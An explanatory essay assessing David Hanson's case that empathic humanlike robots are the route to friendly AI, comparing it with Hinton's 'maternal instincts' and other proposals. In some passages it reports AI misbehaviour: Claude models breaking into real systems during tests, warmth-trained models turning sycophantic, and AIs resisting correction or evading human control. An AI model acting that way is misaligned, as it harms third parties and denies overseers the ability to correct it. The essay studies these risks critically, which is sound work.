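# David Hanson's Case for Empathic Humanlike Robots as a Route to Friendly AI

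## Who David Hanson is and what he means by humanlike, character and empathy

David Hanson (born 1969) is an American roboticist and sculptor who builds robots with lifelike human faces. His best-known robot is Sophia, which his company, Hanson Robotics, introduced in 2016. In an August 2010 conference talk and a 2011 magazine article, he argued that highly intelligent machines will be safe only if they have a humanlike character and compassion for people. He thought engineers could already start working towards this by building humanlike robots that people come to love. His proposal was part of a wider discussion, then about ten years old, about how to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) "friendly".

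### Training and robots

Hanson came to robotics from art. He studied physics in Texas for two years, then entered the Rhode Island School of Design in 1992 and took a degree in film, animation and video. He told Jewell (2018), in an interview for the World Intellectual Property Organization, that the degree centred on "AI-based narrative". He built his first robotic head in 1995. Ferber (2003), in *The Man Who Mistook His Girlfriend For A Robot*, describes it as a self-portrait on a retractable five-foot stalk that wheeled from room to room and chatted with people using words supplied by a remote operator.

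Hanson then worked as an artist for six years, the last of them at Disney in Los Angeles, where he sculpted theme-park characters and tried out new materials. He got into research through Yoseph Bar-Cohen of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who was developing polymers that act as artificial muscles. In 2002, when Hanson was a graduate student in interactive arts and engineering at the University of Texas at Dallas, Bar-Cohen sent him a plastic skull and gave him a week to turn it into a head. The result had four motors and could make a few unconvincing expressions. His next head, K-Bot, which he showed to reporters at a conference in February 2003, had 24 motors, cameras in its eyes and $400 worth of parts from hobby and hardware shops. When someone there asked what his ultimate goal was, he said he wanted to make a compassionate robot that would be a peer and a friend. Seven years later,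 he presented this goal as a contribution to AI safety.

Hanson was running Hanson Robotics from Dallas by 2005, completed his doctorate in 2007, and moved the company to Hong Kong in 2013. Its early showpiece was an android portrait of the science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick (2005), which recognised faces and answered questions in something like Dick's manner. The original disappeared during an airline journey, and the company built another in 2011. It also built Zeno (2007), a two-foot cartoon boy, and BINA48 (2010), a talking bust of Bina Rothblatt commissioned by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt. Its famous and controversial robot Sophia came after both of the texts in which Hanson made his case.

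### Frubber and the uncanny valley

Older animatronic faces, the kind that film studios and theme parks use, have skins of solid silicone, which does not fold or compress like flesh and takes a lot of force to move. Hanson developed Frubber, a porous rubber that stretches and bunches more like soft tissue. Ferber reports that Hanson and his then fiancée tried 970 combinations of ingredients in their bathroom before they settled on a formula. Under the skin, small motors pull in the same directions as real facial muscles, so an animator can compose an expression muscle by muscle. In a 2005 paper, *Upending the Uncanny Valley*, Hanson, Olney and colleagues wrote that such a head used 10 watts of power, while the rival androids of the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro used up to 3,700. The heads were also light enough to mount on a walking robot.

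Many roboticists thought building humanlike robots was a mistake because of a graph that Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor in Tokyo, sketched in 1970. It shows how much affinity people feel for an object as it grows more like a human being. In *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorised English translation of his essay, affinity rises from the industrial arm to the toy robot and beyond, falls below zero when the likeness is close but imperfect, and recovers only when the likeness is complete. His example is a prosthetic hand that looks real at a glance but becomes eerie when someone shakes it and feels its cold, boneless grip. Movement makes the drop steeper. Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, a moderate likeness, and not to attempt the second.

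Cynthia Breazeal of MIT took that advice seriously. Her robot Kismet had huge blue eyes and an unmistakably mechanical face. She told Ferber that a realistic face would be "doubly creepy" if it moved wrongly. Hanson admired her and was saddened to find her so opposed, but he called the uncanny valley "pseudoscientific".

Hanson countered in 2005 that a face at any level of realism can engage people if the artist designs it well. He accepted that people become more sensitive to small faults as a face becomes more realistic, but argued that no level of realism is inherently repellent. Hanson and colleagues pointed to sculptors such as Ron Mueck, whose hyper-realistic and oddly sized figures draw crowds, and they ran two web surveys. In the first, respondents watched videos of two Hanson robots. 73 per cent found both appealing, 85 per cent thought they looked lively rather than dead, and none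 said that human-looking robots disturbed them. The other survey showed six images, ranging from cartoonish to realistic, and asked whether each was acceptable. Acceptability was 81 per cent for each of the first three images and 70, 75 and 72 per cent for the rest. The team concluded that there was no inherent uncanny valley.

This is a broad conclusion to draw from little evidence. The paper doesn't report the number of respondents or how the team found them, and the people who made the robots also chose the pictures. A face can be acceptable and still unsettle someone. The scores also fall by eleven points at the fourth image, though they stay far above zero.

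Later research has not settled the matter. Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *My Robotic Doppelgänger*, found no support for the uncanny valley either. Mara, Appel and Gnambs, in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants and found that liking rises with human likeness at low and middle levels, but too few studies used very humanlike robots to test the predicted drop. In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, android faces did produce that drop in ratings of how likeable, friendly and relaxing they seemed.

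Hanson's case requires only that a sufficiently good artist can make a realistic robot that people like, which is much easier to believe than that the uncanny valley is a myth. Aaron Edsinger, a fellow roboticist, said in Design News (2007) that most builders avoid making their robots look too human, but that Hanson "pulls it off" through his attention to facial detail. Making realistic robots appealing was still difficult in March 2011, when Hanson brought the Philip K. Dick android to a physics meeting in Dallas. *A robot with a wink and a smile* (Johnston, 2011) reported that lifelike robots tend to be creepy because a few minor mistakes are enough to make them so.

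### Friendly AI and the two texts

The term "friendly AI" comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and means an advanced AI that acts for the benefit of humans. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he set out to describe how such an AI could be designed. Friendliness in this sense doesn't depend on manners, so a curt machine that reliably served people's good would qualify. Yudkowsky also discussed how an AI's psychology is likely to differ from a human's, and Hanson's emphasis on human likeness fits least well with this part of the tradition he was addressing.

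Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), also organized the Singularity Summit, an annual conference about the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, counted about 600 people at the second summit, in San Francisco, and described the institute's main goal as ensuring that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly. People disagreed about how firmly anyone could ensure this. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought a guarantee unlikely and looked for ways to improve the odds. Ben Goertzel later became chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, but his views on friendliness should not be taken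 as Hanson's.

The abstract of Hanson's talk at the August 2010 summit is headed "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I." His article "Why We Should Build Humanlike Robots" appeared in 2011 in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, reprinted a long excerpt and commented that the problem of friendly AI deserved several approaches, perhaps including humanlike robots. GlobalSpec's *Should Robots Be Humanlike?* presented Hanson's view to engineers in August 2011. Its summary mentioned good science and practical applications but not safety.

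Both texts are short pieces of advocacy for general audiences, not research papers, and their key words have more than one meaning. Hanson does define "awaken". In the article, machines awaken when they "gain creative, free, adaptive general intelligence". This definition is about ability and leaves open whether the machine is conscious.

### Three senses of humanlike

Hanson gives no such definition of "humanlike". He writes of building robots "in our image", which suggests appearance. A few lines later he says the machines must express their feelings in ways people can understand, which involves social behaviour such as eye contact, timing, facial expression and conversation. He also says they must appreciate human values, which concerns motives, meaning what the machine is trying to bring about and why.

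Research on reactions to robots has the same ambiguity. According to *The inversion effect on the cubic humanness-uncanniness relation in humanlike agents*, human likeness covers outward appearance, behaviour and inner states, which questionnaires tend to lump together. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* notes that most of the research has dealt with appearance.

A robot can be humanlike in one sense but not in another. K-Bot looked human but did very little. Kismet had an infant's social manners, but its face was clearly unlike a child's. The Philip K. Dick android is more instructive because it had both a human face and a human manner. Its software drew on Dick's novels, letters and interviews and used latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique that places passages with related vocabulary near one another. When a visitor asked a question, the program retrieved twenty closely related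 answers from Dick's interviews, estimated how acceptable each would be as a reply, and returned the best. If the question gave it too little to work with, an ordinary chatbot took over. The android could sound like a man with convictions, but its choice of answers never depended on wanting anything for the person in front of it.

People attribute motives to things that have none, even things without a human face. A reader of the GlobalSpec post passed on a story from a friend who investigated workplace accidents. Workers who had named a pallet-loading robot "George" came to expect that it would know not to swing its arm while they stood within reach. The story is a second-hand anecdote, but it shows how easily people can get the impression that a machine has a considerate mind.

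Hanson's safety claim is about motives. Appearance and social behaviour play a supporting role. He told Jewell that a humanlike interface makes an empathetic connection with people easier. When applied to motives, "humanlike" is closer to "like a good human being" than to "like people as they are". The article calls humans "brilliant, beautiful, compassionate, loveable" and does not include spite or greed in that list. In an interview with Deutsche Telekom, he said human ethics come from imagination and "the motivation to do right by people" as well as from rules.

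### Character, and three things called empathy

Hanson uses the word "character" for what unifies such motives. He means an agent with goals, relationships, growth and a moral disposition, like the protagonist of a story. The idea is a natural one for Hanson, who studied film and sculpted figures for Disney. He calls the software meant to produce character the "character engine". The Dick android had only a persona. It had a recognisable voice and opinions but no goals of its own.

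"Character" can mean a figure in a drama or a person's moral quality, and Hanson's argument draws on both senses. Iago, the villain of *Othello*, is a full dramatic character, with goals, relationships and a vivid presence. A machine could likewise meet every dramatic requirement and still be dangerous, so its moral disposition has to be specified separately. Hanson does this in the Foresight Institute excerpt, where he calls for "raising robots to be kind, loving, and giving".

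Empathy also needs careful definition, because the word covers at least three things in discussions of Hanson's robots. Recognised empathy is the ability to detect what a person feels. Displayed empathy is behaviour that looks caring, such as returning a smile or mirroring a worried frown. Compassion is being moved to act for another's good, whether or not it shows, and it does not follow from the other two. Hanson does not distinguish between them. Talking to Jewell about Sophia, he went from mastering facial expressions (display) to giving machines a "better understanding of human emotions" (recognition) and straight on to "friendly machines that care for humans" (compassion).

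A con artist can recognize and display emotion perfectly yet have no compassion. He sees that a widow is lonely before she mentions it, softens his face at the right moment, remembers her husband's name, and then empties her bank account. His skill at recognition and display helps him steal more. A shy nurse who says little and rarely smiles displays almost no emotion, but her compassion is clear when she notices that a patient is in pain, stays past the end of her shift, and argues with a doctor until someone changes the prescription.

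The nurse does need some ability to recognize emotion, because if she could not tell that her patient was suffering, her good will would be useless to him and might do harm. A compassionate machine would therefore have to read people too. The nurse can do her patient good without showing emotion herself, though. Hanson could fairly reply that a patient who sees only a blank face may not trust her or tell her where it hurts, so he has a reason to demand that machines express their feelings intelligibly. But such expression informs people only if the machine has the disposition it expresses.

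In a short, pleasant conversation, the con artist would score higher than the nurse on any measure of warmth. They differ in how they behave when kindness requires sacrifice or when nobody is watching, and a demonstration of facial expressions does not test that.

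## The argument that intelligent machines must be humanlike to be safe

One paragraph of Hanson's 2011 article carries the whole safety argument. The Foresight Institute's *Will building humanlike robots promote friendly AI* reproduces it. In steps, it runs:

1. Machines will one day awaken to general intelligence.
2. Awakened machines will be safe only if they understand people deeply, feel compassion for them and appreciate their values.
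3. Only a humanlike character makes such cooperation possible.
4. Nobody can add these values after the awakening.

Conclusion: people should start raising kind robots now.

Hanson states premises 2, 3 and 4 and the conclusion in nearly these words. The numbering and premise 1 are reconstructions. He writes about what machines will need when they awaken and assumes that they will. Premise 2 is about compassion and premise 3 is about character, but he never explains why compassion could come only from a character like ours.

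Hanson first warns that machines may become dangerous if people do not humanize them. Three sentences later, he makes the stronger claim that peace is possible "only if they have humanlike character". Someone can accept the warning and still doubt that humanlike character is the only way to avoid the danger.

Premise 4 depends on how a machine acquires its character, and therefore on Hanson's plans for raising robots. Under premises 2 and 3, an awakened machine must have compassion and a humanlike character to be safe. Hanson never writes that these traits are enough to make a machine safe. But he recommends kind robots as a way to peace, and that recommendation is much weaker if a kind robot could still do terrible harm.

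### Safety without compassion

One reader of the GlobalSpec post wanted a washing machine to wash well and saw no reason to make it resemble a person. Hanson could agree, because premise 2 covers only awakened machines. A counterexample would have to be a general intelligence that is safe without humanlike motives.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) describe several candidates in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for preventing disasters from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means machines that perform at or above the human level in many domains. One candidate is the "oracle", a system that only answers questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an oracle could be "just a calculator", with no goals of its own. Another is a machine with very easily satisfied goals. It would get nearly its maximum reward as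 long as a certain signal continued, and people could cut the signal if it misbehaved. It would have little to gain from attacking anyone, though it might have a reason to hide its misbehavior.

Hanson has a good reply to the oracle, which is that his definition of awakening includes the word "free" and an oracle is not free. Sotala and Yampolskiy also doubt that oracles would remain limited to answering questions. A trading firm makes more money if its program can trade within a fraction of a second, without waiting for human approval. Doctors who come to trust an expert system may follow its advice automatically, until in effect it makes the decisions. If people will keep turning oracles into agents, someone has to work out what makes an agent safe.

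A value learner is a harder case for Hanson. This hypothetical agent observes what people do, infers what they want, and acts to bring it about. It would have to understand people very well, but it would not need friendships, feelings or a life story. Building one would be difficult because people's desires change and conflict, and people also have desires about their desires, like the addict who wants a drug and wishes he didn't. Sotala and Yampolskiy still judge value learning the most reliable long-term approach, if anyone can make it work.

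The value learner counts against either premise 2 or premise 3, depending on what Hanson means by "compassion". If he means being moved to act for another's good, premise 2 is close to a truism, since a free and powerful machine is unlikely to be safe for people unless something in it favours their good. But the value learner arguably has compassion in this sense without a humanlike character, which would make premise 3 false. If he means the warm feeling that people have, premise 3 is more plausible, but premise 2 is false, because the value learner would be safe without the feeling.

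Nobody has shown that a value learner would stay safe at superhuman ability. The possibility that it would is enough to cast doubt on the claim that intelligent machines can be safe only if they are humanlike, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to build a safe machine.

### Compassion without safety

People have compassion and general intelligence, and they still do great harm to one another. Some of that harm comes from compassion itself. For example, a hospital director might move his nephew up the transplant list out of love, and a stranger would die as a result.

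According to *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), people tend to avoid empathising with strangers and grow tired of empathising. When the researchers gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic psychology experiments, it readily expressed empathy for strangers. Displaying empathy requires no sacrifice from a chatbot, so the result is no evidence that a machine would treat strangers fairly when fairness did require one. The result does suggest that machines need not copy every limit of human empathy.

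Power makes human compassion even less reliable. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite psychological research in which people who feel powerful devalue those with less power, see them as objects to manipulate, and feel less compassion for their suffering. Most people also have outside reasons to be kind, because they live among equals who can retaliate, withdraw their help or call the police. An awakened machine might have no equals, in which case a copy of human compassion would be operating in the conditions where compassion is least reliable in people.

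Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, makes the more basic objection that care is morally neutral. By "care" he means the way things matter to someone, and members of a drug cartel care about their operation as much as the staff of Médecins Sans Frontières care about theirs. Care becomes ethical only under further constraints, including accountability, respect for autonomy, and not dominating others. Care in this sense is broader than compassion, which is directed at someone's good. But the constraint on domination applies to compassion too, because a machine could sincerely want what is best for people and still give them no say in it.

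Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, ran into this difficulty with a plan similar to Hanson's. He suggested teaching early machines to recognise human happiness and unhappiness, then building the results into more advanced machines as emotional values. He later withdrew the idea. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that such a machine could maximise happiness by altering people, even against their will.

Hanson can answer that he asked for more than compassion. A machine that also appreciated human values would know that people want to run their own lives, and would leave their brains alone. This is a fair reply, but it depends mostly on the requirement that machines "appreciate our values", which is the hardest of his conditions to specify and the one that a lovable face helps least to meet.

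### One path among several

Sotala and Yampolskiy use "human-like" more narrowly in their survey than Hanson does in his article. They are interested in machines that learn human values because their minds work like human minds, whether or not the machines have faces.

They see attractions in the approach. Human values are too complicated to write down in full, but people pick them up anyway. A machine that learned as people do might acquire them too, including the parts nobody can put into words. Some of the proposals they review draw on virtue ethics, the tradition in which people become good through habit and practice. This is the best support in their survey for premise 3, and it is close to Hanson's idea of raising robots.

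Sotala and Yampolskiy first question how humanlike a machine would have to be to be safe. A small departure from the human pattern might produce values that most people would reject, and avoiding this could require very detailed knowledge of the brain. Even an exact copy would carry some risk, because a few people sincerely argue that humanity should die out, and relatively small injuries can change a person's behaviour drastically. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this the "safe *Homo sapiens*" problem and note that it remains unsolved, though they think engineers might be able to design a humanlike machine without these faults. They also worry that a mind built on the human plan might be hard to upgrade, and that designs that were easier to improve could overtake it whether or not they were safe.

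They rank humanlike designs among the two most promising long-term approaches, expecting them to be less reliable than value learning but possibly easier to build. The Foresight Institute was more cautious, qualifying its support with "perhaps". Both see value in Hanson's proposal without accepting his claim that only humanlike machines can be safe. That seems right. Without that claim, his argument gives a reason to fund this work alongside other approaches, but no reason to think that safety depends on it.

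### Machines wiser than people

Hanson's later statements partly answer the objection that human compassion isn't good enough. At a conference in Guangzhou in December 2017 he said he hoped for "super benevolent, super beneficial, super intelligence". Pressman (2017), in *Robot Developer Warns Artificial Intelligence Developments Could Lead to Catastrophe*, reports that he wanted such a machine to understand how its actions would affect a whole civilisation and to seek the greatest good for the greatest number. He feared that developers in a rush would neglect this. In 2018 he told Jewell that he wanted machines with more than human intelligence, creativity, wisdom and compassion. By 2024 he was calling his aim "super wisdom", according to the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's interview *David Hanson's Vision for Sentient Robots* (2024). The interview also covered giving AI compassion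 and biological drives.

A machine that weighs everybody's good and foresees the effects of its actions would not favour those close to it. But it would be safe because of the ways it differs from people, which weakens premise 3. "Humanlike" now describes the starting point, or an ideal that no human being has reached. Hanson never withdrew the "only if" in his 2011 claim, but his later position fits better with the weaker claim that human goodness is the best model available and engineers should try to improve on it.

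The improved version has its own danger. Hanson told Jewell that AI should activate "a dopamine-reward cycle in people" so that they would want truth, creativity and the greater good. He was probably thinking of something like a well-designed game, since he also talked about gamifying the pursuit of global well-being. Still, a machine that changes what people want, for their own good, is uncomfortably similar to the one that led Hibbard to withdraw his plan.

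### Vulnerable machines and artificial mothers

Two later proposals have the same structure as Hanson's argument: machines are becoming powerful, and only a certain kind of caring will make them safe. In *Science Robotics*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) wrote that existing work on artificial empathy covers recognising and performing emotion but not feeling it, and so promotes sociopathic behaviour. They concluded that "artificially vulnerable, fully empathic AI" is necessary to protect people.

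The team supplies a mechanism that Hanson's 2011 paragraph lacks. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, a member of the team, had developed it with Kingson Man in 2019. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes a machine that tries to balance certain internal variables representing its "integrity" or "health". Bad actions upset this balance, which good actions restore. Damasio says an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

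The comparison with sociopaths supports part of the argument, since a sociopath can read and imitate emotion and still hurt people. But sociopaths are dangerous because they have selfish desires and little concern for others to restrain them. A machine without selfish desires might not need that restraint. Vulnerability also does not produce concern for others by itself. It gives a machine a reason to protect its own health, but the machine has a reason to look after people only if its designers tie its health to people's health. The designers then have to decide which actions count as bad, which is the old problem of specifying values.

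Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, sees self-preservation as the source of the danger. Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reports that Hinton told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that any smart AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Hinton argued that people cannot keep such agents submissive, because agents much smarter than people will find ways around their control. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, so he proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts". He expected most such machines to keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because a mother who loves her child doesn't want to stop caring whether it lives.

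Hanson hoped that people would raise robots as members of the human family, while Hinton wants the machines to be the parents. Both present their approach as necessary. Hinton called his proposal "the only good outcome" but admitted that he did not know how to achieve it technically. He kept returning to the idea, and TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as saying "you can't fire your mother" to explain why he prefers AI mothers to AI assistants.

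That line also shows what is wrong with the proposal, because a baby gets fed when it cries but doesn't decide where the family lives. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and friend of Hinton's, told Egan that Hinton had framed the matter wrongly and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, preferred collaborative relationships between people and AI to instilling human values in machines. Another weakness in the analogy is that social pressure, as well as instinct, makes mothers care for their babies, as Hinton himself mentioned, and a superintelligent machine might not be subject to that pressure.

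In October 2026, Hinton himself raised a further doubt about whether a protective drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) attempts to build a drive that would last. It proposes that a neural network learn care first, as a child does, and then hold that care fixed so that the network cannot trade it away for later rewards. Hanson's argument needs a similar guarantee, because a machine's compassion cannot keep people safe if it disappears when the machine improves itself.

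### Character without a face or body

The closest current practice to Hanson's proposal is AI companies' work to train character into language models, the programs behind chatbots, rather than into robots. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models describes a character with good values and care for the people it deals with, and relies more on judgement than on rules. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that "care" is one of them, and that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

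Later developments fit a good deal of Hanson's argument. In 2011 he wanted engineers to work on the moral disposition of machines before they became very capable, and leading developers now do so. Their models are also humanlike in social behaviour, and to some extent in their stated values, because they learned from human writing.

But the same practice removes the reason for building robots, because if a developer can train a character through text, a humanlike face is at most a useful addition. The companies also do not treat compassion as the foundation of safety. OpenAI bases safety on faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries and under human oversight. Anthropic ranks support for human oversight above Claude's ethical judgement, because training might have given the model flawed values without anyone noticing.

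They have reason to be careful, because trained character can be fragile. Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher at the University of Southern California, told Crable that a little prompting could make chatbots adopt psychopathic or manipulative personas, while strongly kind prompts left them "just kind of neutral". She also said that a few wrong answers to trivia questions, such as the capital of Germany, could set off toxic behaviour. Sotala and Yampolskiy make a similar point about small brain injuries.

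Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) provided more serious evidence from four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

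Later that month, Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quoted Hinton's view that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". That description fits the incidents better than malice does. The incidents also show a limit of compassion as a safeguard, because compassion restrains an agent only if the agent believes there is somebody to hurt. A person who thinks he is playing a video game shoots without pity. But the models did not stop to check when the game began to look real, as someone who cared enough would have done.

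Four incidents in unusual tests show that trained character can fail when other safeguards are already down, which is when Hanson's argument most depends on it, though they cannot show how often it fails. He could reply that the training taught these models to behave like a caring character without giving them the motive to care, and that such a motive has to grow through long experience of living with people.

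## Character engines, consumer demand and raising robots among people

Hanson expected robots to acquire this motive gradually, in the homes of people who liked them enough to buy them. Engineers would supply a character engine, customers would pay for better versions, and families would raise the robots.

### What the character engine did

The fullest early accounts concern Zeno, a cartoon-like robot boy that Hanson named after his son. Two programs ran the robot. According to Computer Graphics World's *Brain Power* (2008), Hanson's character engine handled language, personality, conversation and perception. It remembered faces and speech, so Zeno could recognise a child it had met before. The other program was Massive, which film studios used to animate the crowds in *The Lord of the Rings* by letting thousands of digital figures react independently to their surroundings. Its maker, Massive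 Software (2007), explained that the program took in video from a camera in Zeno's eye so that the robot could move appropriately and "respond emotionally".

Most of Zeno's emotions therefore came from the animation software Massive. Programmers at Hanson Robotics had previously coded the rules for lifelike movement by hand, and Hanson found Massive much easier to work with, though it made only the display of empathy easier.

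Hanson said that Zeno would get "smarter and more aware over time" and would one day tutor children in many subjects. His team had the more modest technical aim of making the robot seem aware enough for a user to form a simulated relationship with it. They also began work on an open standard, the Adaptive Character Engine, that would connect AI components from different developers. The published descriptions of Zeno's software cover seeing, remembering, talking and making facial expressions, but none mentions a component that would make the robot want anything for the child.

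Hanson regarded compassionate robots as a goal he had not yet reached. In a TED talk, *Robots that "show emotion"* (2009), he demonstrated a robot that detected smiles and frowns, and said that such perception was very important for making machines empathetic. According to DigitalCast's transcript, he contrasted the billions spent on machines that kill with character robotics, which "could plant the seed for robots that actually have empathy".

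By 2017 he was describing a shorter route. GovTech Singapore's *Soulful Robots* quotes him as saying that if engineers give robots an intuitive, natural interface, "we are as a result creating computers that understand us", and that such machines converge on human values "to some extent". But an intuitive interface is not enough to make a machine understand people, since a light switch is intuitive to use and understands nothing about its user.

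### Why customers would pay for compassion

Hanson argued in his 2010 talk that consumers would fund the missing work. People already love characters, so they would buy robots that are good characters. They would prefer a robot that can follow a conversation to one that can't, so the developer with the better character would sell more and could spend more on the next model. To keep improving their robots, developers would eventually have to make machines that really understand and care about people, and ordinary competition would thus produce friendly AI.

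Hanson put the market at over $35 billion a year, growing by 18 per cent annually. He gave Zeno's price as $2,500, though two years earlier he had imagined a price of around $200. The difference matters because the loop needs a lot of buyers. A family might spend $200 on a birthday present, but few would spend $2,500. The company later came closer to the original figure with Professor Einstein, a small robot that cost $299 in 2017. It taught science, turned to face its owner and stuck out its tongue.

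The scheme is attractive because no government or charity has to pay for safety. Its early steps are plausible, since customers can easily tell whether a robot remembers them and understands what they say. Competition should therefore improve recognised and displayed empathy. The step from there to compassion is the problem, because buyers reward robots that seem caring and may be unable to tell whether they actually care.

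Suppose an old man tells his robot that he has stopped taking his blood pressure tablets because he feels fine. One model urges him to ring the doctor and reminds him at breakfast. A rival model says it is glad he feels well. He will probably enjoy the rival's company more, and if he has a stroke the following year, perhaps nobody will think to blame the robot. The first model's developer may therefore lose the sale despite having made the better friend.

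Hanson could answer that people value honest friends, and that flattery becomes easier to recognize over time. Families, doctors and product testers could also notice what the owner misses. Such outside checks would help, but they are an addition to Hanson's loop, which relies on the customers.

### Warm language models and Character.AI

An experiment on chatbots tested whether making a machine seem more caring also makes it more trustworthy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote language models' replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style, adding empathy and validation while trying to keep the content the same. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), lists 1,617 conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages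 in the dataset. The team trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the team's example, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one offers sympathy and tells him he is right.

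Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training process alone does not explain the warm models' loss of accuracy. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

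The experiment trained models to display empathy, so it did not test what a machine with real compassion would do. It also involved no buyers, so it cannot show which version people would have paid for. But the result does count against the hope that making machines seem more caring will also make them care. The team had predicted it because people who want to seem warm often soften the truth or tell white lies, and language models learn from what people write. Machines that learn warmth from human beings, as Hanson wanted, could also learn this habit. Developers may be able to train for warmth and accuracy together, but they need a reason to do so other than pleasing the user.

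Character.AI found a large market for its characters, chatbots that played friends, therapists and romantic partners. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that state attorneys general claim the company held chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. One user, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to his relationship with one of the characters. In 2026 the company settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide.

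Two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and were promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, 2026). The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), and the assets it put up for sale included users' private conversations. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named a winning bidder for the platform at over $32 million and said that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and other assets. It has said that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s.

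The case is limited evidence about Hanson's loop, because a settlement does not establish fault, a company can go bankrupt for many reasons, and a chatbot is not a household robot. Still, the first step of the loop occurred when users became attached to characters, though the characters' promises did not bind the company. The last step requires customers to leave for a more caring rival, but the visible pressure to protect users came from lawsuits and public officials. Even if the company's failure was a market correction, it came after the harm, and Hanson was worried about machines for which a correction after the harm would be too late.

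### Why the values have to come first

Premise 4 of Hanson's argument is that once machines are truly smart, it will be "too late to ask the machines to suddenly adopt ...", as he wrote in the passage that the Foresight Institute reprinted. He gave no reason, but Hinton's point about mothers suggests one. Just as a loving mother doesn't want to stop caring, a machine with no concern for people would have no reason to want to start. Goertzel and Pitt cite the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems will very probably try to protect their existing goals.

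This makes premise 4 plausible for a machine that can refuse correction. Intelligence alone does not give a machine that ability, since developers still change the character of very capable language models by retraining them. The deadline therefore comes when people can no longer correct the machine, and they may be able to postpone it. Goertzel and Pitt want the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved, and want machines to have a built-in motive to consult others before changing themselves.

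The premise also makes any early mistake more serious. If a powerful machine will defend whatever values it has, it will defend those from a bad upbringing as firmly as those from a good one. The need to start early also doesn't favor any particular method. Hanson's method was to raise robots as "members of our human family". Ford (2013) reported in *Genius Machines* that Hanson and Ben Goertzel were planning robotic toddlers, which would combine Hanson's software with OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build general intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has similarly suggested that people trying to align a robot's goals with human ones should look to parents, babysitters and preschool teachers.

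### Goertzel's case for a robot in the home

Goertzel made the most detailed case for raising robots in an essay for Hanson Robotics. Like Sotala and Yampolskiy, he starts from the complexity of human values, and he notes that many philosophers have found flaws in attempts to reduce them to rules. He argues that connecting brains directly to computers might transfer values one day, but nobody knows when the technology will be ready. He therefore proposes that robots learn values through shared experience with people. The robots would make eye contact, read emotions, mirror expressions and seem worth bonding with. They would live and work among people, face real moral decisions alongside them, and absorb their values. A machine with these core values could then extend them by reasoning or with the help of expert rules.

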